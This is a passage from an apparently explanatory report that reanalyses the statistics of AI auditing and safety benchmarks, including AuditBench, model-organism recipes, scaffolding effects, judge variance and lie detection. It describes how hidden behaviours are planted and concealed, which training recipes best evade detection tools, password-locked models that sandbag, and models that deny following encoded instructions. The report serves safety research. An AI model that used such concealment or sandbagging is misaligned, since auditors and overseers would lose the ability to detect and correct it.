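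The choice of tool matters a great deal on average but hardly at all on the hardest models. On document models with SFT, scaffolded text completion succeeds in 86.6% of runs, compared with 40.2% for the default agent. On transcript models with KTO, the hardest group, no tool beats the default agent by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve do worse. Each tool had 224 runs on this group, so the standard error of a difference from run noise can be as large as 4 points, and a best lead of 2.1 points is no evidence that any tool helps there.

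A floor effect in the hardest group may hide differences between the tools. If the agent always found three of the 14 behaviours and never found the other eleven, its average would be 21%, close to the observed 22.2%. The real results are surely less extreme, but the default agent reliably finds flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion by chatting.

Sheshadri and colleagues link text completion's success on document models to how those models were trained. The models learned their behaviour from documents, and text completion asks them to continue a document. The tool's average lead of 22.5 points over the default agent therefore depends on the mix of models in the benchmark. Half of these are document models because the designers wanted a balanced experiment. If the benchmark had included only the hardest group of models, the lead would have been about 2 points or less.

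An average can also hide effects that cancel out. On average, the five white-box tools score 6.7 points higher than the default agent on document models with SFT and within a point of it on transcript models with SFT. With KTO, they score 3.5 points lower on document models and 3.8 points lower on transcript models. Because the four groups are equally large, the overall difference is less than half a point, and an evaluator who saw only that figure would conclude that white-box tools make no difference.

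The five tools also differ in performance. Honesty steering scores 13 points below the default agent overall, so the other four must average about 3 points above the default for the five together to match it. Honesty-steered models often report faults they don't have, and the agent wastes time on false leads.

The differences are largest in individual pairings of tool and model. One behaviour, Anti-AI Regulation, makes a model sceptical of specific laws on AI. On the document model with SFT concealment, the default agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8, activation oracles to 14, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion to 15. For Contextual Optimism, no white-box tool helped, but scaffolded user sampling succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document model with SFT and in 14 on the corresponding transcript model. When the target generated the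 user's messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the target treated such people. Sparse autoencoders provide little benefit on any group of models as a whole, so their success with Anti-AI Regulation is mostly an interaction between the tool and the test case.

### A reversal between two sets of tools

The clearest reversal is the one with the Petri transcripts, mentioned at the start of the report. Petri is itself an auditing agent that holds long conversations with a target, following a list of scenarios. The investigator receives summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations and can open the full transcripts. For two behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues give the number of successes in 64 runs, 16 on each of the four models with that behaviour:

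| | Animal Welfare | Defer-To-Users | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default agent | 60 | 17 | 38.5 |
| Agent with Petri transcripts | 37 | 41 | 39.0 |
| Mean | 48.5 | 29.0 | 38.75 |

A model with the Animal Welfare behaviour withholds information when a user might harm animals. A model with the Defer-To-Users behaviour agrees with users even when they are wrong.

The calculation follows the invented tables at the start of the report. The method effects are −0.25 and +0.25 runs, so their sum of squares over the four cells is 0.25. The case effects are +9.75 and −9.75, so theirs is 380.25. For the default agent on Animal Welfare, the main effects predict 38.75 − 0.25 + 9.75 = 48.25 successes, but the actual number is 60, so the interaction is 11.75. The interaction has the same size in all four cells, so its sum of squares is 552.25.

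| Source | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 0.25 | under 0.1% |
| Cases | 380.25 | 41% |
| Interaction | 552.25 | 59% |
| Total | 932.75 | 100% |

The two methods perform almost equally on average across these two behaviours, but an auditor who used the better method for each behaviour would succeed in 101 of 128 runs, compared with 77 or 78 for either method alone.

These shares come from two behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues singled out because the methods differ on them in opposite directions. Any pair chosen that way will show a large interaction, so the shares do not describe the whole benchmark. The published averages imply that, on the other twelve behaviours together, the default agent succeeded in about 31% of runs and the agent with Petri transcripts in about 26%. Decomposing the variance across the whole benchmark would require the underlying counts, but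 the paper shows success rates for the full set of cells only in a chart.

How the investigator agent acted explains part of the reversal. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with most of the planted behaviours. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as default agents did. In half of those runs, they used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which default agents almost never raised. The transcripts therefore helped with a behaviour that appears over several turns of conversation, but distracted the agent from one it would have found by asking. Different scenarios, or an agent less inclined to trust the summaries, might well give a different result.

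### The traces that planting leaves behind

A tool can also succeed by detecting traces of the training that planted a flaw, rather than the flaw itself. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Julian Minder and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning (further training on data about a single topic). According to a summary of that work in *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), amplifying the average difference between the two versions was often enough to bring out the planted behaviour. Minder and colleagues also found that the traces faded when the training data included unrelated material.

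Szablewski and colleagues then asked how much the recipe for a model organism matters when the behaviour stays the same. They planted three harmless quirks in small language models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion. In most cases the quirk shows only when its topic comes up.

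The suite uses seven recipes for each quirk. Six start from a finished chat model and train it further on transcripts, on documents, or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Each of these three methods has a pure version and a version mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh recipe, *integrated DPO*, goes back to an earlier stage of the model's development and repeats its original preference training, with less than 2.5% of the data changed or added to favour the quirk. It is meant to resemble a flaw that arises during normal development. The suite contains 61 models across two families of base model.

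A quirk that shows up in more answers is easier to detect, regardless of how it was trained in. To control for this, Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the versions of a quirk appeared about equally often on relevant prompts, mostly within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. *AuditBench* has no such control, so some of its gap between models trained on documents and models trained on transcripts could come from differences in how strongly they show their behaviours.

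Even with this control, the recipe had a large effect. The table below covers the submarine quirk in OLMo 2, a model whose developers published all its training data. The detection score comes from applying the logit lens to the difference between the trained model and its ancestor. It is the average probability the lens assigns to words related to the quirk at the model's last layer.

| Recipe | Relevant prompts with the quirk (%) | Detection score |
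|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5 | 0.03 |
| Later DPO, mixed data | 77.5 | 0.10 |
| Later DPO, pure data | 74.9 | 0.21 |
| Transcripts, mixed data | 76.6 | 0.16 |
| Transcripts, pure data | 75.2 | 0.69 |

The integrated model shows its quirk slightly more often than the model trained on pure transcripts, but its detection score is about a twentieth as high. Szablewski and colleagues left document models out of the main comparison, and so out of the table, because the quirk leaked into these models' answers on unrelated topics, so an investigator could find it without looking inside the model.

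For activation oracles and steering, integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest score for practically every quirk and both base models. This is close to a main effect, with the recipe making detection harder in general. The order of the other recipes changed with the quirk, the detection technique and sometimes the base model. Even integrated DPO was not among the hardest recipes when the logit lens was applied to the Italian-food quirk.

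Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a quirk from activation oracles. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, it lowered the oracles' accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and left it about the same in four. Szablewski and colleagues used at least as much unrelated data as Minder's group, and they contrast their results with the consistent fading that group reported. Benchmark designers cannot assume that a version with unrelated data mixed in is the harder test.

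The source of the training text also affected detection. When Szablewski and colleagues rebuilt the submarine models from entirely synthetic examples, the quirk appeared about as often as before but was generally harder to detect with steering and the logit lens.

Quirks were much harder to identify in models made by *distillation*, in which a new model learns the quirk from the answers of a model that already has it. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the original models and in 16.3% on the distilled ones. Accuracy on the distilled models also varied with how the original model had been trained. It was 28.9% for training on transcripts, 21.7% for documents and 5.6% for DPO. Distilled models may be harder because they learn the quirk only from a chatbot's normal prose, whereas ordinary model organisms also pick up the odd style of their training text.

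Chance in training seems to explain little of this. Szablewski and colleagues trained the cake models three times with the data in different orders, and the scores varied far less between these runs than between recipes. This check is weak, however, because the techniques detect the cake quirk poorly, and low scores leave little room for variation.

The study is more informative about cases than about tools. Each technique is scored on its own scale, with a percentage for the oracles, a rating from 1 to 5 for steering, and a probability for the two lenses, one of which is a variant called the Jacobian lens. The scores therefore can't be subtracted from one another to find the best technique. The quirks are also trivial and the models tiny by current standards. The lessons that carry over to *AuditBench* are that "a model with this behaviour" is not a well-defined test case until the recipe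 is known, and that four recipes are a small sample of those researchers could have used.

### An error in half of the recipes

Sheshadri and colleagues found a more mundane effect of how cases are made. To check the quality of their first set of models, they had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for strange behaviour they had not planted. In 2,240 of the transcripts (20.3%), the target continued past the end of its reply and made up the user's next message. All but five of these transcripts came from models with KTO concealment.

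The cause was a mistake in the KTO training data. An average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message as the target output instead of an assistant's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained all the affected models and repeated every experiment. In a targeted test of the worst model, the share of responses with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

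This kind of error affects many columns of the table at once. Up to 28 of the 56 models shared it, so testing more behaviours with the same recipe would not have averaged it out. It could also have affected some tools more than others, because user sampling gets the target to write user messages, which the faulty models had learned to do unprompted.

The main findings were the same before and after the correction. The March 2026 post does not mention the error and appears to describe the earlier models. It also ranked scaffolded tools first, and found document models easier to audit than transcript models and SFT models easier than KTO models. It reports a success rate of about 37% for the default agent, compared with 35.5% in the corrected paper. The retraining may not explain the whole difference, because other details of the set-up may also have changed between the two versions.

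Three of the retrained models were checked and kept 95.4% of the base model's performance on instruction-following tests. But the retraining had other side effects. Some models gave a specific parameter count for the fictional system they were playing, which they could not have known, and some went off on tangents. An auditor may mistake these oddities for the hidden flaw, which the scoring counts as a miss.

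### Newer tools on the same models

Because *AuditBench* is public, other researchers can add methods to the comparison without building new cases. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* adds two methods based on *model diffing*, which means comparing a fine-tuned model with the version it came from or with some other reference. One of them isolates the planted behaviour by keeping only the strongest direction of change that fine-tuning made to the model's weights. It improved substantially on earlier methods for document models but stayed near the baseline for transcript models.

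The same interaction appeared with text completion, although that tool works very differently. This strengthens the suspicion that document training leaves a concentrated trace that many tools can detect. If so, a series of new methods could each set a record average score on the benchmark by improving on the half that was already easier.

The second method, *adversarial decoding*, amplifies the differences between the words the fine-tuned model and the reference model are likely to produce. It matched the first method's performance and does not strictly need the original model, since a model instructed to behave safely can serve as the reference. This helps outside auditors, who may have no earlier version to compare with. In Szablewski and colleagues' own experiments, techniques generally did better with a reference model than without one.

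*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* raises doubt about whether the test models behave as documented. The researchers tested a new auditing method on the smaller versions of the *AuditBench* models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. Before applying the method, they checked whether each of 13 models showed its documented behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show it more often than the ordinary Qwen model, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

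Only seven of the 13 models passed, and the new method worked on all seven. The researchers had registered these criteria in advance, which guards against picking the models on which the method happened to succeed. Still, the result covers only models that show their flaw often. The six that failed may still have the behaviour, since a model that shows it on 40% of the prompts would also fail. Sheshadri and colleagues, who used their own prompts and a lower bar, found that all of their main Llama models showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained model. But when a tool misses a flaw, the model may show little of it, and an average over all models counts that as a failure of the tool.

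### How far the results reach

The 56 models contain 14 behaviours, each planted in four models. The cautious analysis therefore averages each tool's lead across the four models that share a behaviour and treats the 14 averages as the sample. If those averages have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 5.3 points, as in the earlier example with 14 cases.

On that assumption, the three scaffolded tools are too close to rank, since they lie within 6.4 points of each other. Scaffolded text completion's 22.5-point lead over the default agent is much more secure, and would lose statistical significance only if the standard deviation between behaviours were above 39 points. A spread that wide is possible, since the Petri transcripts trail the default agent by 36 points on Animal Welfare and lead it by 38 on Defer-To-Users, but those two behaviours were picked because they are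 extremes.

This calculation covers new behaviours planted with the same four recipes. The recipes are a much smaller sample, combining only two ways of planting a behaviour with two ways of concealing it. Text completion's lead falls from 46 points with the easiest recipe to 2 or less with the hardest, and testing a hundred more behaviours would not show how large the lead would be with a fifth recipe. Sheshadri and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend testing tools on many training configurations. Whether a tool with such an uneven lead is superior depends on how one defines superiority.

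Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of the models to choose tool settings, such as the strength of steering and the filters for white-box results. These 12 covered six behaviours, with both ways of planting but only SFT concealment. The tools may therefore do better on them than on new models. The white-box tools showed a gain in a group where six of the 14 models had been used for tuning, but they showed no gain on the transcript models with SFT, where the same proportion had been used. Animal Welfare, Defer-To-Users and Anti-AI Regulation were among the six behaviours, so both the Petri reversal and the success of sparse autoencoders involve models that the tool builders had already worked with. Separate averages for the eight behaviours not used for tuning would show how much this matters.

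All the main results come from one base model, Llama, and one investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. Szablewski and colleagues found that changing the base model sometimes reordered their recipes, so the ranking of tools on Llama may not hold for other models. The investigator affects the ranking more directly, because each score depends on how well the agent uses the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, agents never used it. On the document models whose behaviours scaffolded text completion reliably brings out, agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Both tools rely on the target's ability to continue a text, so most of the gap comes from Claude Haiku 4.5 using the plain version poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolds to matter less as agents improve. If so, a stronger investigator could shrink the largest difference in their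 table even with the same tools.

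## Experiments that vary the benchmark, the format and the prompt

*AuditBench* varied the tool and the target model but kept the task wording and the scoring fixed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) varied the conditions around the test to see how much they change a model's measured safety. Six language models answered the questions of four safety benchmarks, once directly and three times through scaffolds, which are programs that call a model in a set pattern. The "methods" here are therefore ways of deploying a model, and their designers did not intend them to make it safer.

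### Six models, four configurations, four benchmarks

The models, all in versions from February 2026, were DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran in four configurations:

- *Direct*: the model receives the question in a single call.
- *ReAct*: the model alternates between reasoning and actions, with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt.
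- *Multi-agent*: a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, looking for bias, flattery and errors, and the first copy may revise it once.
- *Map-reduce*: the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls ("workers") answer one each without seeing the rest, and a final call combines their answers with the original question in view.

BBQ has 800 questions about social bias, and the right answer to many of them is that the passage does not say. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A set of 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that sound harmful. Another 500 questions measure sycophancy. In each, a user expresses views and then asks for the model's opinion, and the score is the share of answers that do not simply agree. A language model judges the responses to the refusal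 prompts. The other three benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a program can read off the chosen letter.

The full design has 2,617 × 6 × 4 = 62,808 responses, and Gringras analysed 60,112 of them. Most of the rest are 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from an older Gemini model by mistake, which leaves Gemini 3 Pro with three benchmarks. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and the analysis plan, including a margin of ±2 points for counting a scaffold as equivalent to direct use.

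### Where the variance lies

| Source | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1 |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9 |
| Model | 1.5 |
| Configuration × benchmark | 1.5 |
| Model × configuration | 0.5 |
| Configuration | 0.5 |
| Residual | 77.6 |

The shares add up to slightly less than 100% because the missing Gemini cells unbalance the design.

The residual is large because the analysis uses single responses, each scored 0 or 1. If a model is safe on 75% of a benchmark's questions, its scores are a mixture of zeros and ones, and the averages for the benchmark, model and configuration cannot predict which responses get which score. The analysis has no term for the individual question, so differences in difficulty between questions in the same benchmark go into the residual, along with chance and a small three-way interaction (about 0.8%). Much of the residual is probably stable. Gringras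 paired each model's direct and scaffolded answers to the same question, and only 14.8% of the 46,354 pairs differed in classification.

Gringras stresses that the benchmark explains about 33 times as much variance as the configuration. This ratio depends heavily on how hard each benchmark's questions are. Under direct use, the models scored 90.8% on BBQ, 83.5% on TruthfulQA, 74.5% on XSTest and OR-Bench, and 33.8% on sycophancy. These averages imply that differences between benchmarks account for about 21% of the variance under direct use, but only about 3% without the sycophancy questions. An easier set of sycophancy questions would have greatly reduced the benchmark's share without any change in the models. Gringras acknowledges that the low sycophancy score may reflect a stricter test.

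The configuration can reduce safety even with a share of only 0.5%. Averaged over all responses, map-reduce lowered measured safety from 75.9% to 68.6%. This drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1) amounts to one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered safety by 0.8 points, which is within the equivalence margin.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

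The small average effect of the multi-agent scaffold conceals large effects on individual benchmarks. The table gives the change from direct use in whole percentage points:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| TruthfulQA | +1 | +4 | −19 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5 | 0 | +7 |
| Sycophancy | 0 | +2 | 0 |

Only four of these twelve effects were demonstrably within the 2-point margin. The multi-agent scaffold's loss on BBQ comes from questions whose passage contains the answer. Accuracy on those fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while accuracy on questions with no answer in the passage rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. Apparently, a critic that checks for bias makes the model answer too often that it cannot tell. Leaving out BBQ would change the scaffold's average effect from −0.8 to about +2 points, so even the sign of the effect depends on which benchmarks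 are included.

Splitting the results by model reveals a reversal on sycophancy, where map-reduce had almost no effect on average. The table shows the percentage of non-sycophantic answers:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
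| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

With about 500 questions per cell, each change has a standard error of around 3 points, so the changes for Opus and Llama are far larger than noise. Opus drops from first place to third. A developer who knew only the average effect of +0.4 points could not predict how map-reduce would affect either model.

Some of Opus's loss may come from unreadable answers, which the main analysis counts as unsafe. Across the three multiple-choice benchmarks combined, Opus gave no readable choice in 5.7% of map-reduce responses, and excluding such answers reduces its loss from 14.7 to 10.7 points.

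Gringras also suggests that the reversal may occur because the sub-questions carry the social pressure forward. When Opus split up a sycophancy question, its sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions about half the time, compared with a quarter for Llama. Opus gave a non-sycophantic answer in only 18.7% of the cases with such a mention, compared with 46.0% of the others. But the two groups contain different questions, and Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

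### The same questions without answer options

A smaller experiment put 220 questions to five of the models in two formats, multiple choice and free response. The first three rows below show the percentage of safe answers. The last two rows are controls without safety content and show the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
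| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changes the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, but differences in scoring could also explain the change. A program reads the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judges the open-ended ones. In the controls, open-ended answers scored lower on MMLU, which suggests that the judge isn't lenient about everything. It could still be lenient on particular benchmarks, because it used a different set of instructions for each. Gringras therefore attributes the differences to the whole measurement procedure and not to a change in how safe the models are.

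The effect of format also depends on the model. On the sycophancy questions, Opus scored 42.1% with options and 75.0% without, whereas GPT-5.2 went from 57.1% to 60.0%. GPT-5.2 therefore led with options and Opus led without them, but this is weak evidence that format reverses the order, because the experiment had only 70 sycophancy questions. On the 500 multiple-choice questions of the main study, Opus led GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5%, so the choice of questions may account for part of the change in order.

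Models lose points under map-reduce partly because they usually leave out the answer options when they split up a question. Gringras recorded 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of answer options in 75 of the original questions, but in at most five of the inputs to any one worker. In a test with 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ, adding the options to every worker's prompt recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama. Much of the apparent loss of safety on these two benchmarks thus comes from a scaffold that doesn't pass the answer options to the workers. An application that never asks multiple-choice questions might not suffer that loss.

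The scoring rule can matter as much as the format. Gringras checked five exploratory findings with a simple program that detects refusals by keywords. Relying on that program would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. For example, DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests under a scaffold got 14.2 points worse when scored by keywords, but 3.6 points better when scored by the language-model judge.

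### Can four benchmarks rank the models?

Gringras also asked whether an average over the four benchmarks and four configurations can rank the models. To answer this, Gringras estimated the generalizability coefficient *G*, the share of the variance in average scores that reflects stable differences between models, treating the benchmarks and configurations as samples from larger populations. For the five models with complete data, the estimate is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

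That interval covers almost everything from a useless ranking to a very good one. Other versions of the analysis are no more precise. *G* is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions, where the interval runs from 0.00 to 0.75.

A *G* of exactly zero usually results from the way analysts estimate variances. They take the observed variance between the models' averages and subtract the part that interactions and noise alone would produce. With so few models, the result can easily be negative. A true variance cannot be negative, so analysts usually set the estimate to zero, which makes *G* zero as well. The models may still differ in ways that a larger experiment would detect.

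The interval is wide mainly because only five models were tested. Opus was safe in 80.5% of its responses, while the other four models ranged from 66.8% to 70.5%. Gringras computed the interval by repeatedly drawing five models at random from these five, with repeats allowed. About a third of the draws leave out Opus and include only the other models, whose rates are nearly tied.

Adding benchmarks would raise *G*. Gringras projects a *G* of 0.51 for 12 benchmarks and 8 configurations. Almost all of that improvement comes from the benchmarks, since tripling their number would raise *G* to about 0.50 if they were the only source of error. On the same assumption, a *G* of 0.8 would take about 48 benchmarks, although this figure has all the uncertainty of the original estimate.

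Gringras concludes that a composite score should not decide whether a company deploys a model, and calls separate reporting for each model and benchmark "a necessary statistical consequence" of the interval. That claim is too strong. The interval includes values at which the composite would rank models well, so these data don't establish whether the composite is reliable. A decision to deploy also usually depends on a model's absolute score rather than its rank, and so needs a different coefficient. The case against a composite may be stronger for such decisions, because benchmark difficulty then counts as error. The reversal on sycophancy is the better argument for separate reporting, because even a reliable average would conceal it.

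Another problem is that Gringras used Opus as the main assistant in building the evaluation pipeline. Small decisions in such a pipeline can affect one model much more than the rest. For example, Llama often reasons at length before it answers, and counting the last answer in a response instead of the first raised its BBQ score in one condition from 76.7% to 93.0%. Similar decisions might have favoured Opus without anyone noticing. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions.

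Gringras repeated the main analysis without Opus. The loss from map-reduce shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remained clear, while the small effects of the other two scaffolds lost statistical significance. The conclusion about map-reduce therefore doesn't depend on Opus. However, much of the estimated variance between models depends on Opus's lead over the others, and this check can't show whether that lead is real. To find out, another team would have to repeat the study with a pipeline built by a different model, as Gringras recommends.

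### Rewording and damaging the prompt

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the prompts of eight benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning, in small ways that left the right answers unchanged. The changes included typos, split words, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, irrelevant context, and paraphrases of the question. The main models tested were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families.

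For each model and benchmark, Romanou and colleagues divide the variance of the answers into two parts. If *q* is the share of a question's versions that the model answers correctly, the part due to questions is the variance of *q* between questions, and the part due to prompts is the average of *q*(1 − *q*). Suppose one model always answers half the questions correctly and never the other half, while another answers every question correctly in half of its versions. Both score 50%, but all of the first model's variance comes from the questions and all of the second's from the prompts.

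By this measure, changes to the prompt account for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than about 25% in the two commercial ones. These figures are upper limits. Each version ran only once, so, as Romanou and colleagues point out, the prompt's share also includes any chance variation in the answers.

A single change to the prompt altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure counts even swaps between two nearly tied models, so the pattern across types of change is more informative. The worst word-level change lowered each model's score by 7.1 to 9.4 points on average, which is close to a main effect. The worst padding lowered scores by 5.4 to 21.6 points, depending on the model, which is closer to an interaction. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left the rankings fairly stable, with rank correlations with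 the original order of about 0.9 when the prompt contained no worked examples. For padding with quotation marks or blank lines, the correlations were only 0.63 to 0.67.

There is less evidence on how the wording of prompts affects tests for misaligned behaviour. In a five-day pilot project, researchers took prompts from three evaluations, which covered honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy. They rephrased the prompts in 26 ways and tested 14 models, running each original prompt 20 times and each rephrased version four times. The effects were inconsistent across models and evaluations. On sycophancy, almost all the models changed more between rephrased versions than between repetitions of the original prompt, and presenting the situation as hypothetical generally made them more sycophantic. But each evaluation used only two or three original prompts, so the repetitions reduced noise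 without showing whether the results would hold for other prompts.

### Judges and items

When a language model scores the responses, the choice of judge also adds variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured this variation on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which also funded the study. Four models answered 36 prompts, and after a few exclusions three judges rated 141 responses, using several wordings of the judging instructions. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, differences between responses within a hazard category for 20.8%, the interaction between judges and responses for 16.7%, and the interaction between judges and wording for 12.4%. The wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%.

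These are shares of the uncertainty in an average, whereas Gringras divides the variance of single answers, as do Romanou and colleagues. Averaging over 141 responses removes most of the variation between responses, but averaging over three judges leaves much of the variation between judges, so judges can account for most of the uncertainty even if they differ much less than the responses do. More data from the same judge doesn't reduce the variation between judges. On 2,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time.

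A judge's general strictness doesn't affect the order of the models. An interaction between the tested models and the judges could change the order, but Messing doesn't estimate it. The 43.8% is therefore a reason to be cautious about absolute safety scores, but it is little evidence about whether one model is safer than another.

On MMLU, which needs no judge, about 80% of the variance of the average score came from the questions and only 2.7% from the prompts. Messing had excluded one prompt from this analysis. It did not ask for a letter as the answer, so many responses were cut off before they gave one. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

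That exclusion helps explain why prompts account for a small share of the variance here but a large share in *Brittlebench*. Messing compared four reasonable wordings, which gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, whereas Romanou and colleagues deliberately introduced errors and odd formatting. Romanou and colleagues also analysed each model on each benchmark separately, so their total variance excludes differences between models and between benchmarks.

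In all three studies, the test material (the benchmark or the individual question) is a major source of variation. In Gringras's and Messing's data, changing the configuration or wording has a small effect on average as long as the model still receives everything it needs to answer in the required form. The effect is larger when the change removes something it needs, such as the answer options in map-reduce or the instruction to give a letter. *Brittlebench* is the exception, since putting quotation marks around a prompt removes nothing but can still lower performance a lot.

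Interactions are often larger than the corresponding main effects. In Gringras's data, the interaction between configuration and benchmark is about three times the main effect of configuration. On AILuminate, the wording matters mainly through its interaction with the judge. Messing examined results from 17 models under six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks for AI agents, and found an interaction between model and scaffold with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the interactions are independent, switching scaffolds changes the gap between two models by an amount with a standard deviation of 7 points, because the change combines four interactions (two models under two scaffolds). The leaderboard's published intervals, which account only for variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Intervals that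 also accounted for the choice of tasks and scaffolds separated none.

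## Comparisons of detectors, steering methods and defences over many datasets

Model organisms take effort to build, which is one reason *AuditBench* covers only 14 behaviours. Researchers who study detectors or steering can often use ordinary datasets, and some have tried their methods on hundreds of cases. If cases vary as much as the earlier examples assumed, 113 independent datasets would reduce the standard error of one method's lead over another from 5.3 points (for 14 cases) to 1.9. As the choice of cases adds less error, other weaknesses of the comparison become more important.

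### A toolkit test on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders lead to better probes. Each of its 113 datasets consists of short texts labelled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. The ordinary probes were five standard classifiers, from logistic regression to a small neural network, trained on a language model's raw activity. The autoencoder probes used only the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts. Probes were scored by AUC, the probability that a probe rates a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

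A method that is worse on average can still be useful if it does best on some datasets and researchers can tell which ones. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose a method for each dataset as a practitioner might, by picking the one with the best score on validation data. They then recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with the five standard methods and once with the autoencoder probes added.

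With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than without autoencoder probes in the toolkit. Adding methods can lower the test score because some methods score best on the validation data by luck. If the researchers had picked by test score instead, adding a method could never have lowered the result, and the autoencoders would have looked useful or at least harmless.

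The autoencoder probes didn't help under harder conditions either. When there were few training examples or the classes were very unequal, the practitioner chose them on up to 40 datasets, but the average gain wasn't meaningful. On eight datasets where the test texts differed in style or language from the training texts, they often did worse than logistic regression. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French.

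The autoencoder probes beat the standard ones on only 2.2% of the datasets. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a slight advantage for such probes, but on a single dataset, which may have been one of these exceptions.

Kantamneni and colleagues found another possible explanation. Bricken's group had used all the words of a text in its probes, whereas the 2.2% win rate came from probes that used only the last word. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the autoencoder probes all the words, on 60 of the datasets, the win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they compared those probes with a better standard probe that also used all the words, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on a weaker standard probe.

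### Honesty training and lie detection

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared a much wider range of techniques on only five cases. Two use the ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7. In MASK, the model's instructions push it to lie about facts, and in Harm Pressure it gives wrong answers to people who seem to plan harm. The other three use specially trained models. One does mathematics badly unless the prompt contains a password, one follows encoded instructions and denies doing so, and the third is the hidden-objective model that Anthropic's four teams audited.

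No technique could use labelled examples from these settings, because the overseers who most need a lie detector usually can't check the answers. On average, the models answered honestly 27% of the time. Training them on unrelated examples of honest answers raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt to be honest raised it to 65%. More elaborate techniques, such as steering the models' activations towards honesty, did worse than simple training and prompting.

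The gains varied widely by setting. The best combination reached roughly 80% or more in three settings but made the least progress on the model with the hidden objective, where honesty training achieved 36% and prompting 10%. Adding random noise to a model's internal activity ranked poorly on average and did nothing for honesty in most settings, but it worked extremely well on the password-locked model. An evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities would therefore want to use that technique.

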